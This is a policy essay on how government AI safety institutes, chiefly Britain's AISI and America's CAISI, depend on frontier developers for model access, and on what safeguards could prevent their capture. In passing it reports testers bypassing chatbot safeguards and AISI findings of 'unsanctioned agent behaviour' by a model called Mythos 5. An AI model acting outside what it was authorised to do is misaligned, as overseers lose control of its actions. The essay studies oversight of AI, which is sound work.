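# Safeguards to protect government AI safety institutes from capture by AI developers

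## What are AI safety institutes, and how do they depend on developers?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United Kingdom and the United States created the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was renamed again in October 2026. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said that AI companies cannot "mark their own homework". He meant the frontier developers (here called "developers"), firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models.

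Those companies also hold most of what an examiner needs. A developer owns the model, knows how it works and what its own tests found, and employs or once employed many of the people able to test it. An institute therefore has to get much of its access, information and staff from the companies whose products it reports on, which calls the independence of its judgement into question from the start.

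### From a developer's offer to a finding

No law in Britain or the United States requires developers to hand over models to the institutes, so testing is voluntary. The developer and the institute agree on terms, and the developer then gives government testers access to the model, often before its public release (pre-deployment testing). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the terms that CAISI reached with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI's evaluators may test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and specialists from other agencies may take part.

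Much of what testers can learn depends on which version of the model they get. A publicly sold model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a pathogen may learn only that the refusals work. To find out what the model could do for someone who bypassed the refusals, the tester needs a version without them. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, only the developer can supply that version. According to Edwards, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none.

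The testers then run a set of evaluations, which AISI calls a "suite", because no single test can establish what a model can do. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that building these suites took thousands of hours and that AISI evaluated 16 models that year. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. AI agents, which carry out many steps without a human prompting each one, are harder to evaluate. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods would check only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so an evaluator could miss a serious mistake in the steps before the booking.

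The institute gives its results to the developer, which may fix the fault before launch. AISI reportedly found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, and developers fixed them before launch. The institute may also brief ministers and security agencies, and it may publish its findings. But part of the public record of its work comes from the companies it tests, which report some of its findings in system cards, the documents they issue with models to describe their tests. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' cards listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

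A licensing authority can stop a firm from operating if the firm fails to supply enough evidence. AISI and CAISI have no such power and can only offer findings. The American government did block Mythos and Fable for a time in 2026 through export controls, but the Commerce Department made that decision after a contest among advisers and officials close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and according to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

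Capture would be harder to detect in a testing body than in a licensing authority. A licensing authority that grants permissions it should refuse leaves a record of each decision, but outsiders would struggle to notice if a testing body asked easier questions, started later or left a finding out of a report. However, a developer has less to gain from capturing a body that cannot stop a release, though a favourable assessment from a government tester has some value with customers and legislators.

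### AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

The British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI has been part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026, after the government dissolved its previous department. It has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

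AISI cannot compel developers to do anything, and ministers have shown little wish to change that. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. A peer asked three months later about binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research and again referred to existing regulators. AISI does have influence through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, its contributions to regulatory regimes, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI.

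The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and rewrote its mission. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the president had ordered federal agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence". After that order, CAISI took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

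CAISI's mission combines testing with service to industry. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the institute as "industry's primary point of contact" within the federal government. The institute is meant to reach voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed support for the spread and adoption of AI through the US economy first among CAISI's focus areas.

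CAISI is small. Transformer reported that it has less than a third of AISI's staff, but that many people rate its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns as director four days into his tenure in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. No law sets out CAISI's duties or requires developers or other federal agencies to follow its advice. A bill before the House of Representatives in mid-2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its existing role into law.

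Unlike both, the EU AI Office is a regulator with binding powers as well as a testing body. The European Commission launched it in May 2024 within DG Connect, its technology department, and began a large hiring push for the office in July 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, and request corrective measures if a provider breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The office does not license individual models before release.

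Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have also set up institutes, most of them inside a ministry, a public research body or a university.

### The channels of dependence

AI safety institutes depend on developers most plainly for access to models. A developer that grants access by agreement can narrow it or let the agreement lapse. The Associated Press pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit the access of the private evaluation firms they have been promoting and dispense with those firms' evaluations. AISI and CAISI have no stronger legal position, although snubbing a government would probably do a company more harm than dropping a contractor. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, along with its funding and computing resources, but developers could withdraw that access.

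Even with access to a model, a tester who can only send prompts and read responses cannot see what data the model was trained on, what the developer's own tests found, or how much the test version differs from the one the public will get. The institute has to ask the developer, and it often cannot check the answers independently. Developers' reluctance to share this information is partly reasonable, because it is commercially valuable and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate a system while keeping the data confidential, which might ease the conflict between scrutiny and confidentiality without removing it.

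Computing capacity matters because developers usually run their most capable models on machines they own or rent, so tests of those models also run there. An institute with its own capacity can at least run models that anyone may download, and can keep its tools and results to itself. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for Britain's institute, pointed to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that the government had announced that September. Britain has also accepted help in kind from developers for work outside the institute. In October 2026 the government promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI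 and will not evaluate those companies, but the same arrangement would be much more awkward at a testing body.

Skilled staff also come largely from the developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. Such recruits know where a model is likely to fail and which of a company's assurances need checking. They may also have friends at their old employer, own shares in it, or hope to go back.

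Institutes depend on developers less directly for money, since taxpayers fund both AISI and CAISI. But an institute with a small budget relies more on what developers provide for free, and CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget. Developers can also help decide whether an institute gets funding. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more funds and support. That request could reflect a wish for a competent tester or a preference for a voluntary body over a regulator.

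The last channel is control over what an institute publishes. A company that shares confidential information will want some say over the report, and an institute that fears losing access for its next test may withhold findings without being asked. Ministers can also forbid publication.

The table sets each dependence beside the safeguard that addresses it most directly.

| What the institute needs | Who can withhold it | Proposed safeguard |
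|---|---|---|
| Models to test | Developers | Statutory access right: a power in law to require a model for testing |
| Technical information | Developers | The same power, extended to documents and test records |
| Computing capacity | Developers and cloud companies | Public compute: capacity that a government owns or controls |
| Skilled staff | Developers, as rival employers | Competitive pay, with rules on shareholdings and on moves to and from developers |
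| Money | Governments and legislatures | Ring-fenced budget, or a compulsory levy on the industry |
| Freedom to publish | Developers by contract, ministers by instruction | Publication right: freedom to publish without the consent of either |

Other proposals concern the institute as a whole. A government could give it some independence from ministers and from departments that promote industry, or have an inspector general or another outside body oversee it. Institutes in several countries could test the same model together, and regulators in different countries could review one another's work.

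### Capture, political control and cooperation

Developer capture is a lasting bias in an institute's choices or findings towards developers' interests and away from the public's, caused by the developers' influence. Political control is influence over the institute by ministers or a president. The two can serve the same ends, but they need different remedies. For example, a legal right to obtain models from a company does not protect an institute from being told by its own government to keep quiet.

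Transformer attributed the removal of Burns, who had been chosen as director, partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, his former employer. The government could have removed him without any company asking it to, though a rival of Anthropic might have been pleased.

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. This case is harder to classify because the government gave the order, which makes it political control, but any developer with an unflattering report on the way stood to gain. The institute's officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three of them there. Critics of the closer tie told the Associated Press that they feared politicised decisions and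 findings softened out of deference to the technology industry. Others argued that it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation favours American developers, whether or not they had any part in creating it. An official who carries it out is following instructions. Describing this as capture by developers would require evidence that their influence shaped CAISI's mission. Without that evidence, the duty remains a political choice, which voters and legislators may dislike.

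Much of the contact between institutes and developers is legitimate cooperation. A developer helps an institute do its job when it provides a model without safeguards, explains an odd result or fixes a flaw before release. This cooperation stays legitimate as long as the institute decides what to test and what to conclude, which outsiders can judge better if they know the terms. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website about CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The removal made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the cooperation was legitimate, but it isn't evidence either way.

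Dependence on developers creates a risk of capture but does not prove it. AISI recruits senior staff from developers and needs their consent for its most important tests, but it has also found flaws that those companies then had to fix. These findings are some evidence of independence, though perhaps weaker than they seem, because developers benefit from learning of dangerous flaws before their customers do. They therefore have reason to welcome such findings and publish them in system cards. A finding that the developer wanted to keep secret would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

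## What is regulatory capture, and how could it be detected in a testing body?

Developer capture is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets a public body to serve its interests. Scholars developed the idea by studying agencies that set prices, grant licences or supervise banks. AISI and CAISI do none of this, so each theory of capture needs some adjustment before it applies to them.

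### Regulation for the benefit of the regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can force people to pay or obey, which no company can do. According to Stigler, industries want to use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for their products and fix prices. In return they offer political parties votes and resources. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each person loses so little that finding out about the policy and fighting it isn't worth the trouble. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

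A testing institute does not grant subsidies or licences, but its tests might become a condition for a government contract or a future licence. Established developers would then gain from tests that they can already pass and newcomers cannot afford. On Stigler's theory, a captured institute could therefore be too strict with some developers and too lenient with others.

Some of Stigler's evidence concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found higher limits in states where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he took the last result as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's objection that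 states with long railway hauls may have been more sparsely populated, in which case heavy trucks endangered fewer people. Regulators with no wish to help the railways could therefore have set the same limits.

Stigler also mentioned a rule in Texas and Louisiana that let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. Road safety gives no obvious reason for the difference. A single detail that only the industry's interest explains can be better evidence of capture than a pattern across 48 states, and the same is probably true of testing.

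### An agency that can hide what it knows

Stigler made little distinction between the politicians who create an agency and the officials who run it. The economists Laffont and Tirole (1991) built a model around that distinction. In a simple version, Congress wants to regulate a firm but doesn't know whether the firm's costs are high or low. A firm with low costs can pretend that its costs are high to get more generous terms, so Congress employs an agency to investigate. Sometimes the agency obtains proof that costs are low, and sometimes it learns nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide it and report that it learned nothing, and Congress cannot tell whether that report is honest.

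Suppose that a low-cost firm gains an amount R from Congress's ignorance. It would then spend anything up to R on the agency's silence. It can't simply hand over the money, because bribery is illegal, and indirect favours such as the prospect of a job usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. If the firm must spend 1 + λ to give officials a benefit worth 1, the most that it can offer them is R/(1 + λ). Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a reward, s, for producing proof, as long as

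s ≥ R/(1 + λ).

If R is 100 and λ is 0.25, for example, the reward must be at least 80.

Congress can also make R smaller by giving the firm terms under which low costs bring less extra profit, although the firm will then have less reason to cut its costs. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the way to guard against capture is to reduce interest groups' stake in regulation. They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed, because an agency that can only withhold proof has little to offer a group that wants the proof released.

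The model fits a testing body fairly well. A developer may benefit from the government not knowing about a dangerous capability if disclosure would delay a release or prompt legislation. The institute either finds proof of the capability or doesn't, and a report of no serious problems looks the same whether or not it is honest. So we should expect a captured institute to withhold findings more often than it states falsehoods. It might still publish a lot, as long as none of it hurt the developers.

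Testing is less clear-cut than in the model, however. Testers can disagree about whether an AI system's answers would really help someone make a weapon, so an institute can play down a result without hiding any data. This also makes it risky to reward proof, because a bonus for every danger found would encourage testers to exaggerate. A government could still protect the careers of officials who report bad news.

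### Is a body without powers worth capturing?

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the absence of regulatory powers as a basic feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes. If industries capture agencies to use the state's power to coerce, these institutes should be fairly safe from capture. A developer would probably do better to spend its money lobbying legislators. CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the American government's decision to block Mythos and Fable in 2026, which supports this view to some extent.

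But a developer can still benefit from an institute's approval. It can use government testing to reassure customers, or to argue that a binding law is unnecessary. Some of the policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had a similar worry about companies' voluntary safety commitments. They thought these commitments could set the agenda for regulation and persuade policymakers that developers were already being careful.

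Laffont and Tirole's model gives another reason to doubt that weakness protects an institute. Like an institute, the agency in the simple version above can't bind the firm; it reports to Congress, which acts. How much the firm gains from the agency's silence depends on what others would do with the information. An institute may also be easy to influence if it needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model.

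The objection is therefore strongest while nobody acts on an institute's findings. If legislators, government buyers or regulators began to rely on those findings, developers would have more reason to influence the institute, even if it gained no new powers.

### Capture without a bargain

Stigler, Laffont and Tirole all assume that capture involves an exchange. James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied financial regulation, described a form of influence that doesn't require one, which he called cultural capture. Regulators may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, belong to the same social networks, or regard its people as cleverer or more important than themselves. They can do so sincerely, without expecting a job or a favour.

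This could easily happen in a testing body. Many testers trained alongside the people whose models they test, and some used to work with them. If testers and developers share a view of which risks matter, the institute may never test for the others, even though nobody asked it to leave them out. Research on bank examiners who take jobs with banks is relevant to part of this concern. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported similar criticism, describing the institutes' relationship with industry as productively close but a possible threat to their impartiality.

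Cultural capture is difficult to identify because the beliefs a tester shares with a developer may be correct. A tester who agrees with a developer that biological weapons deserve the most attention might have reached that conclusion independently. Capture would be more likely if the tester's view changed after joining the institute and working closely with developers, or if competent people without industry ties consistently disagreed with it.

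### What experts have seen in American AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who worked on AI policy in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts in 15 of the interviews pointed to agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and solutions that policymakers consider. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, information management in nine, and the industry's status and its influence over the media in seven each.

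Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed attempts to use regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might like to turn their existing practices into law so that their rivals would have to match them.

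Several of the interviewees' concerns apply to testing. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main measure of AI ethics, when it is only a small part of the problem. A developer that persuades an institute to adopt its preferred measurements doesn't need to interfere with the results. Interviewees also described companies withholding information about their models and training data. Wei and colleagues questioned the independence of private auditors and evaluators, some of whom attend the same events as people in the industry and may have a financial reason to please it.

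No interviewee thought companies were trying to achieve capture through the structure of governing bodies. This is only weak reassurance about the institutes, because the American institute was just a few months old at the time.

Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, and non-industry funding for researchers and auditors. They suggested that fully funding NIST, CAISI's parent body, could make the government less reliant on industry's knowledge. They also recommended stricter ethics rules for officials who leave government, outside watchdogs, and access for civil society before officials draft a law. However, most interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough on their own, and many thought targeted remedies could do little about cultural capture.

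Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they covered only American policy. They asked experts which kinds of influence were important, but did not measure how much any of these kinds changed policy. They described their remedies as preliminary and did not test them.

Other scholars have argued that AI is unusually open to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three reasons from Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, a 2025 article in the journal AI & Society: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three apply to the institutes, but they are also good reasons to have an institute, since a government without one would know even less. Metcalf's argument therefore supports building safeguards into an institute more than it supports doing without one.

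Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and violations or contentious readings of laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. They acknowledge that they did not measure how far capture occurs. Their count depends on what journalists choose to cover. It also includes conduct that needn't involve a captured regulator, since a company can break copyright law without influencing the people who enforce it.

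### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing regulatory capture*, set a stricter standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it should first define the public interest in terms others can challenge, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. They also need evidence that the industry intended this change and did enough to bring it about.

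If the public interest lies in prompt disclosure of serious risks, the order that stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments meets the first two conditions of the standard. Proving capture would also require evidence that developers sought the order and helped bring it about.

The public interest is hard to define for AI policy as a whole. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. An institute's own commitments provide a narrower benchmark. If it promises to test for certain dangers and report serious ones, outsiders can ask whether it did so. But developers may have influenced those commitments, in which case the institute could keep every promise and still serve the developers.

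Requiring intent causes a further problem, because cultural capture may involve none. Friendly, impressive staff at a developer can persuade testers of something false without planning to mislead anyone. If we insist on proof of intent, we will miss some lasting bias towards developers, but without that requirement we may accuse testers of capture merely because they agree with a developer's staff.

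I think the answer depends on what someone wants to do with the evidence.

A public accusation or a dismissal calls for evidence close to Carpenter and Moss's standard. A legislature needs much less evidence to require an institute to keep its drafts and test plans, just as auditors examine a company's accounts even when no one suspects fraud.

### Signs of capture in testing

A captured institute could set easy tests, report late, leave out findings or soften its wording, for example by describing "substantial help" to an attacker as "some assistance in limited circumstances".

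Each theory of capture suggests a different sign to look for. Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that a captured institute would withhold findings it already has. Cultural capture would more often affect which tests the institute chooses, because testers who share a developer's assumptions might not notice what they had left out. Stigler's theory suggests comparing how the institute treats established developers and newcomers.

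All of these leave signs that an outsider or an auditor could look for, but honest institutes will sometimes show the same signs.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The tests leave out a serious risk | The institute lacks the skill or time, or another agency covers the risk | A test plan written before discussions with the developer, with reasons for later changes |
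| One developer faces easier tests than its rivals | Its model has different capabilities, or the institute has since updated its tests | Results from a common set of tests for every developer |
| The institute relies on the developer's own measures | The developer devised the best measures available | The choices of qualified testers without ties to the industry |
| The final report is milder than the draft | The developer corrected a mistake, or reviewers found the evidence weak | Both versions, the developer's comments and the reasons for each change |
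| The report comes out after the model's release | The developer supplied the model late, or testers had to repeat their work | The dates of access, testing and each draft |
| The institute publishes nothing | Details would help attackers, or the work is classified | A confidential list of unpublished findings, with the reason for withholding each one |
| The institute publishes only flaws that the developer has fixed | Early publication would put users at risk | Its treatment of flaws that remain unfixed after a reasonable time |
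| Another examiner finds a serious flaw that the institute missed | The examiners had different versions of the model, or one had more time | Details of the versions, methods and hours of testing |

How much a sign of capture should count depends on how often honest institutes show it too. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer sees a 10 per cent chance that developers have captured an institute. Suppose also that a captured institute would stay silent about a particular model 90 per cent of the time, and an honest one 60 per cent of the time because much of its work is secret. Silence should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 14 per cent. Suppose instead that the institute deleted a serious finding at the developer's request, although the evidence had not changed. If half of captured institutes would do this but only 5 per cent of honest ones, the estimate should rise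 from 10 to about 53 per cent.

When a developer reviews a draft report on its model, even honest corrections will tend to make the report milder, because the developer has every reason to point out errors that make the model look dangerous and little reason to mention errors that make it look safe. Repeated changes in the developer's favour are therefore not enough to show capture. An auditor would have to check whether the test data justified each change.

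The developers' system cards don't include CAISI's findings, and the reason is similarly uncertain. CAISI may have been reluctant to embarrass American companies. But it is much smaller than AISI, and it may have concentrated on other risks or reported its findings through classified channels. CAISI's test plans and its unpublished reports to the developers would help to explain the omission, but outsiders have only the companies' accounts of what it found.

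## What does an institute gain and lose by relying on voluntary access?

Voluntary access lets AISI and CAISI test models earlier and more fully than most outsiders can. But developers can withdraw that access, which gives them some influence over an institute that wants to keep it.

### What developers give by agreement

A government can arrange voluntary access without waiting for a law. NIST formally established the American institute in February 2024, and by the end of August OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

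Testing can also be quick. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The UK government used them in an open letter warning business leaders that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before. A statutory procedure with formal notices and appeals would probably have taken longer, though a law could also set short deadlines.

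Cooperation lets testers learn more in the time they have. In one AISI test, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax until testers had sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts. A version without safeguards would have let them skip that step. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that simulates attacks, told reporters that companies also report back after trying to fix the problems testers find. His team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

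There is some evidence that these exchanges lead to safer products. An article from CEPA, a policy research centre, credits AISI with finding more than a dozen biological-weapon vulnerabilities in GPT-5, all of which OpenAI then fixed. Its author held a Google policy fellowship, and Google is one of the companies AISI tests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen these safeguards, so AISI can claim only part of the credit.

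Candour may be the most valuable thing a developer offers, and it is the hardest to measure. A company that admits a flaw to a regulator may give the regulator grounds for a fine. Araujo and colleagues described cooperation as a core function of the first institutes, which linked government, industry and society and left regulation to other bodies. This separation should make cooperation easier, because a developer risks less by showing an embarrassing result to a body that cannot punish it.

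The argument depends on how well a government keeps the two roles apart. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 after someone found a way around their safeguards. Developers might now hesitate to show CAISI a similar weakness, whether or not it had any part in finding that one. If the argument is right, developers should also be less candid with the EU AI Office, which can fine them, than with AISI. Outsiders cannot check this because the exchanges are confidential.

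### A reason to please

In a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, credited the institute's access to "trusted relationships" with developers. A developer may trust an institute because it is accurate and keeps secrets, or because its reports have never caused much trouble. An institute that wants to keep such a relationship has a reason to be lenient.

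Voluntary access also leaves gaps in coverage. The developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, and the public may never learn that they did. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. AISI's staff are also unlikely to reveal a refusal. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, they work under strict non-disclosure agreements and voice their worries about new systems in private.

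An institute's own government may want more from a developer than access to its models. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the renaming of Britain's AISI in February 2025, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. A government can pursue both aims, but a minister who hopes for investment from a company has one more reason to avoid a quarrel with it.

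Even so, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and developers have kept coming back. They need the institute too. CEPA's article noted that government testers know things about national security that developers do not, which makes their advice hard to replace. Independence and cooperation therefore don't always conflict, but they do when publishing a finding would hurt the developer more than the institute's advice helps it, for example when the finding could delay a launch or the problem cannot be fixed.

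### The interruption of AISI's access in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the two sides spent the next eighteen days negotiating a resolution out of public view.

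Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* then reported that developers would need government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their restricted cyber models. A White House official insisted that participation was "voluntary".

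On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to American organisations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access, but Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion, but *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language account of the Financial Times's report, said nobody had confirmed this. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it the same week.

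Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to secure the country's own systems first, and justified the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies". Politico said Anthropic appeared to have complied. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated that the request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.

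It is unclear how many models AISI did not get to test. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treated the request as a bar on testing these models too, but neither company confirmed this, and British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

The White House then reversed its position. The Telegraph first reported the change on 11 October, and Reuters relayed it in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited weeks of talks with the American government and developers, including at a royal gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations.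 He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that AISI regained access after 17 days. That figure matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it probably doesn't measure how long AISI went without models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 almost six weeks before Narayan's announcement, and AISI may have kept access to other models throughout.

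The episode shows that a developer can leave AISI out of an important release without breaking any law or giving a reason. It is less clear how freely Anthropic made the decision. The company had already lost the use of two models to a government order in June, so refusing a request from the same government would have been risky. OpenAI shared Astra, but that does not prove it had more freedom, since American officials may have reviewed that model first.

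The evidence about government pressure is stronger. A foreign government with no authority over AISI apparently interrupted its work with a request to two companies, and British ministers had to lobby that government to restore access. In an interview carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan acknowledged Britain's weak position, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An institute in that position may worry about offending Washington as well as the developers.

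Retaliation for criticism is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. The timing might suggest retaliation, since AISI had recently published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentioned these findings but did not link them to the refusal.

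### When would an honest institute stay silent?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fear of losing access could affect publication. Suppose an institute tests ten AI models a year, and each test is worth 1 to the public. It has also written a critical report that would be worth 3 if published. If it publishes, there is a probability p that developers will cut off its access for a year.

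If the institute withholds the report, it can expect a year of testing worth 10. If it publishes, it gains 3 and can expect testing worth 10(1 − p). It should therefore publish only if

3 + 10(1 − p) > 10,

which simplifies to 3 > 10p. Publishing pays only if p is below 0.3. At a probability of 0.2, publishing is better by 1, and at 0.4 it is worse by 1.

The officials in this example care only about the public, but they still suppress a useful report once the risk is high enough. They also have to act on their own estimate of p, which developers can raise without threatening anyone. If officials thought the risk was 0.1 and a sudden loss of access raised their estimate to 0.35, they would stop publishing such reports. Developers would then have no reason to cut them off again. So a long period of uninterrupted access could mean either that developers tolerate criticism or that the institute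 has learned to avoid criticizing them.

Each proposed safeguard would change a different part of the calculation. Each row of the table changes only one feature of the example. The last two columns give the value of p below which the institute should publish.

| Safeguard | Invented effect | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory access right | Developers must still supply models but stop helping testers, so the institute loses 4 instead of 10 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
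| Publication right | Developers can no longer veto a report but can still end access | Cannot publish | 0.3 |
| Public compute | The institute can still run three of the ten models on public machines, so it loses 7 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Ring-fenced budget | A year without access no longer leads to a budget cut that costs a further 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
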